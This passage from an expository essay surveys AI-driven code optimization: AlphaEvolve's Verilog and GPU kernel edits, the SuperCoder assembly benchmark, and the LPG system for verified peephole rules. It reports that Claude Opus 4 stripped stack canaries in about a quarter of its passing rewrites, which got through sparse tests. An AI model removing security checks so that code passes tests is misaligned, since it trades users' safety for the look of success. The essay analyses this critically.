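AlphaEvolve did better with hardware. Its developers had it edit a circuit design for one of Google's AI chips, written in Verilog, a language hardware engineers use. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. The developers argued that suggestions in the engineers' own language are easier to trust and adopt. The practical gain was small, because other design tools later found the same saving independently.

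They also had it edit compiler-generated code for a GPU kernel, which people rarely read or change by hand. The kernel became 32% faster, and experts checked that the final version was correct. Without the advantage of a high-level language, the review depended on people who could already read the compiler's output.

AlphaEvolve's developers make the strongest claim about readability for a third result, a short function that assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centers. They preferred it to a neural network partly because people could interpret it, debug it and predict its behavior. That is plausible for a function of a few lines, but the evidence for both systems comes from their developers' accounts and specialists' reviews, not from tests of whether other programmers understood the code.

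A search in Python or Verilog can't use some of the tricks that make superoptimized code fast. Massalin's signum depends on the carry flag, which a Python program can't refer to. The search also takes work to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

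### Language models that write assembly

Language models can also rewrite assembly directly, and they can handle much longer programs than earlier superoptimizers. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, collected 8,072 programs with an average of 130 lines, many times the length of STOKE's examples. They gave 23 models the C source and GCC's -O3 output and asked for something faster. They also trained a small model on the task, with a reward equal to the speed-up if the code passed every test and zero otherwise. The trained model is called SuperCoder:

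| Model | Passed every test | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43 |
| SuperCoder before training | 61.4% | 1.10 |
| SuperCoder after training | 95.0% | 1.46 |

These are models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The averages count each failure as a speed-up of 1, assuming that a user would go back to GCC's version. Training made SuperCoder far more reliable, but among the programs that passed, its average speed-up works out at about 1.5, compared with about 1.8 for Claude Opus 4. With eight attempts per program, SuperCoder's average rose to 1.93.

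Some of the results are easier to read than the code they replaced. GCC compiled a C function that counts the ones in a 64-bit number into a loop that examines one bit at a time. Claude Opus 4 replaced the loop with a single popcnt instruction and a return, much as STOKE had done in Kowalewski's tests.

Other changes are easy to read but hard to justify. In roughly a quarter of its successful rewrites, Claude removed the stack canary, a value that the compiler places in memory near a function's return address and checks before the function returns. If a faulty or malicious input has made the function write past the end of an array, the value will probably have changed, and the program stops. Ordinary test inputs don't overflow an array, so the shorter code passes every test and runs slightly faster.

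The tests for each program averaged about nine inputs. Together they ran 96.2% of the lines, so a large part of a program was unlikely to be wrong, but they provide little evidence about rare inputs. Wei and colleagues relied on tests because existing equivalence checkers could not handle the jumps and loops in their programs. Some newer work includes a proof step. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) cites AsmEvo, a system from August 2026 that optimizes assembly for AMD's GPUs and checks that the new code is equivalent to the old.

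SuperCoder provides no evidence on how well models explain their code, because its prompt ruled out comments. One model, DeepSeek-R1, still used its whole output to discuss what the assembly instructions did and how to improve them, and never produced a program that compiled.

Wei and colleagues used language models to sort Claude's changes into nine types, and people checked the results. Changes to loops were the most common, appearing in 68.2% of the successful rewrites, followed by simpler arithmetic in 45.0%. They don't report how often the people had to correct the models. Readers also can't tell from a label such as "loop restructuring" why the new loop gives the same answer.

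### Comments and checked rules

A comment on optimized code can be wrong without affecting how the code runs. Programmers sometimes leave wrong comments, as the outdated one above libc++'s sort 3 shows. Language models can also write them, quickly and fluently, so readers need a way to check comments. One way is to restate the explanation as a claim a solver can test, about which changes would leave the code correct.

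Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*. Their system, LPG, does the same job as Hydra. A language model proposes a general rule with its preconditions, Alive2 checks it, and a separate tool estimates whether the new code is more efficient. In the first stage, when the model replaces constants with symbols, LPG sends any counterexample back to the model so it can try again.

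Their main example comes from a request to LLVM's developers. The code takes a 64-bit number V between 0 and 63, negates it, shifts a copy of the result right by 8 places, and combines the two with an "or". The outcome is all zeros if V is zero and all ones otherwise, so the compiler could test whether V is zero instead. An LLVM maintainer had written about this case, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold."

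The code shifts by 8, but LPG's rule shows that any shift from 6 to 58 places works. Someone might reasonably explain the 8 as moving the number along by one byte, and a trace of the code would not contradict them, but this explanation wrongly suggests that the 8 matters.

The reason is easier to see with eight-bit numbers and V between 0 and 7, where the rule allows shifts of 3, 4 or 5. If V is 6, then −V is 11111010 in binary:

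| Shift | −V after the shift | Combined with −V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 00111110 | 11111110 |
| 3 | 00011111 | 11111111 |
| 5 | 00000111 | 11111111 |
| 6 | 00000011 | 11111011 |

Unless V is zero, −V starts with five ones, and only its last three bits vary. The shift has to move some of those ones into the last three places. A shift of 2 doesn't move them far enough, while a shift of 6 pushes too many off the end. LPG's rule includes the limits but not the reason for them. A reader still has to work that out, although knowing the limits makes it much easier. Liao and colleagues posted the rule in the original discussion, and the maintainer agreed that it was correct and general.

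A floating-point rule is an even better example of an explanation that sounds right but is wrong. One request was to replace the test 2x − 1 = 0 with x = 0.5. The general rule, which replaces 2x + C = 0 with x = −C/2, is valid in ordinary algebra but fails in floating point when C is minus the smallest positive number the format can hold. Half of that number rounds to zero, so the new test is true for x = 0, but the original is false because 2 × 0 + C is C. LPG's rule therefore requires that halving −C and then doubling the result gives −C, and that C is an ordinary finite number.

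LPG generalized 90 of 102 requested optimizations. Of the 81 that involved only integers, it generalized 74, while Hydra generalized 35. LPG's success depends heavily on the language model it uses. The main results used Gemini 3 Pro, while four versions of the smaller model Qwen3 generalized between 28 and 53 of the 62 newest requests. All 62 were made after the models' training data ends, so the models could not have memorized the discussions.

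The comparison with Hydra is less certain than it looks because Liao and colleagues got only 23 successes when they ran its public version on its original 40 cases. Mukherjee and Regehr had reported 30, and Liao and colleagues don't explain the difference. In one case, Mukherjee and Regehr printed a general rule, but the rerun produced a narrower one that still contained a constant from the original example.

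The LPG paper attributes the tool's failures mainly to the details of floating-point arithmetic and the limits of the checker, but by its own count, seven of the 12 failures involved only integers. The check also has a weakness. If Alive2 runs out of time, LPG halves the width of the numbers and tries again, apparently until a proof succeeds. Some of the constants in the 90 rules may therefore have been proven correct only for narrower numbers than the original code uses.
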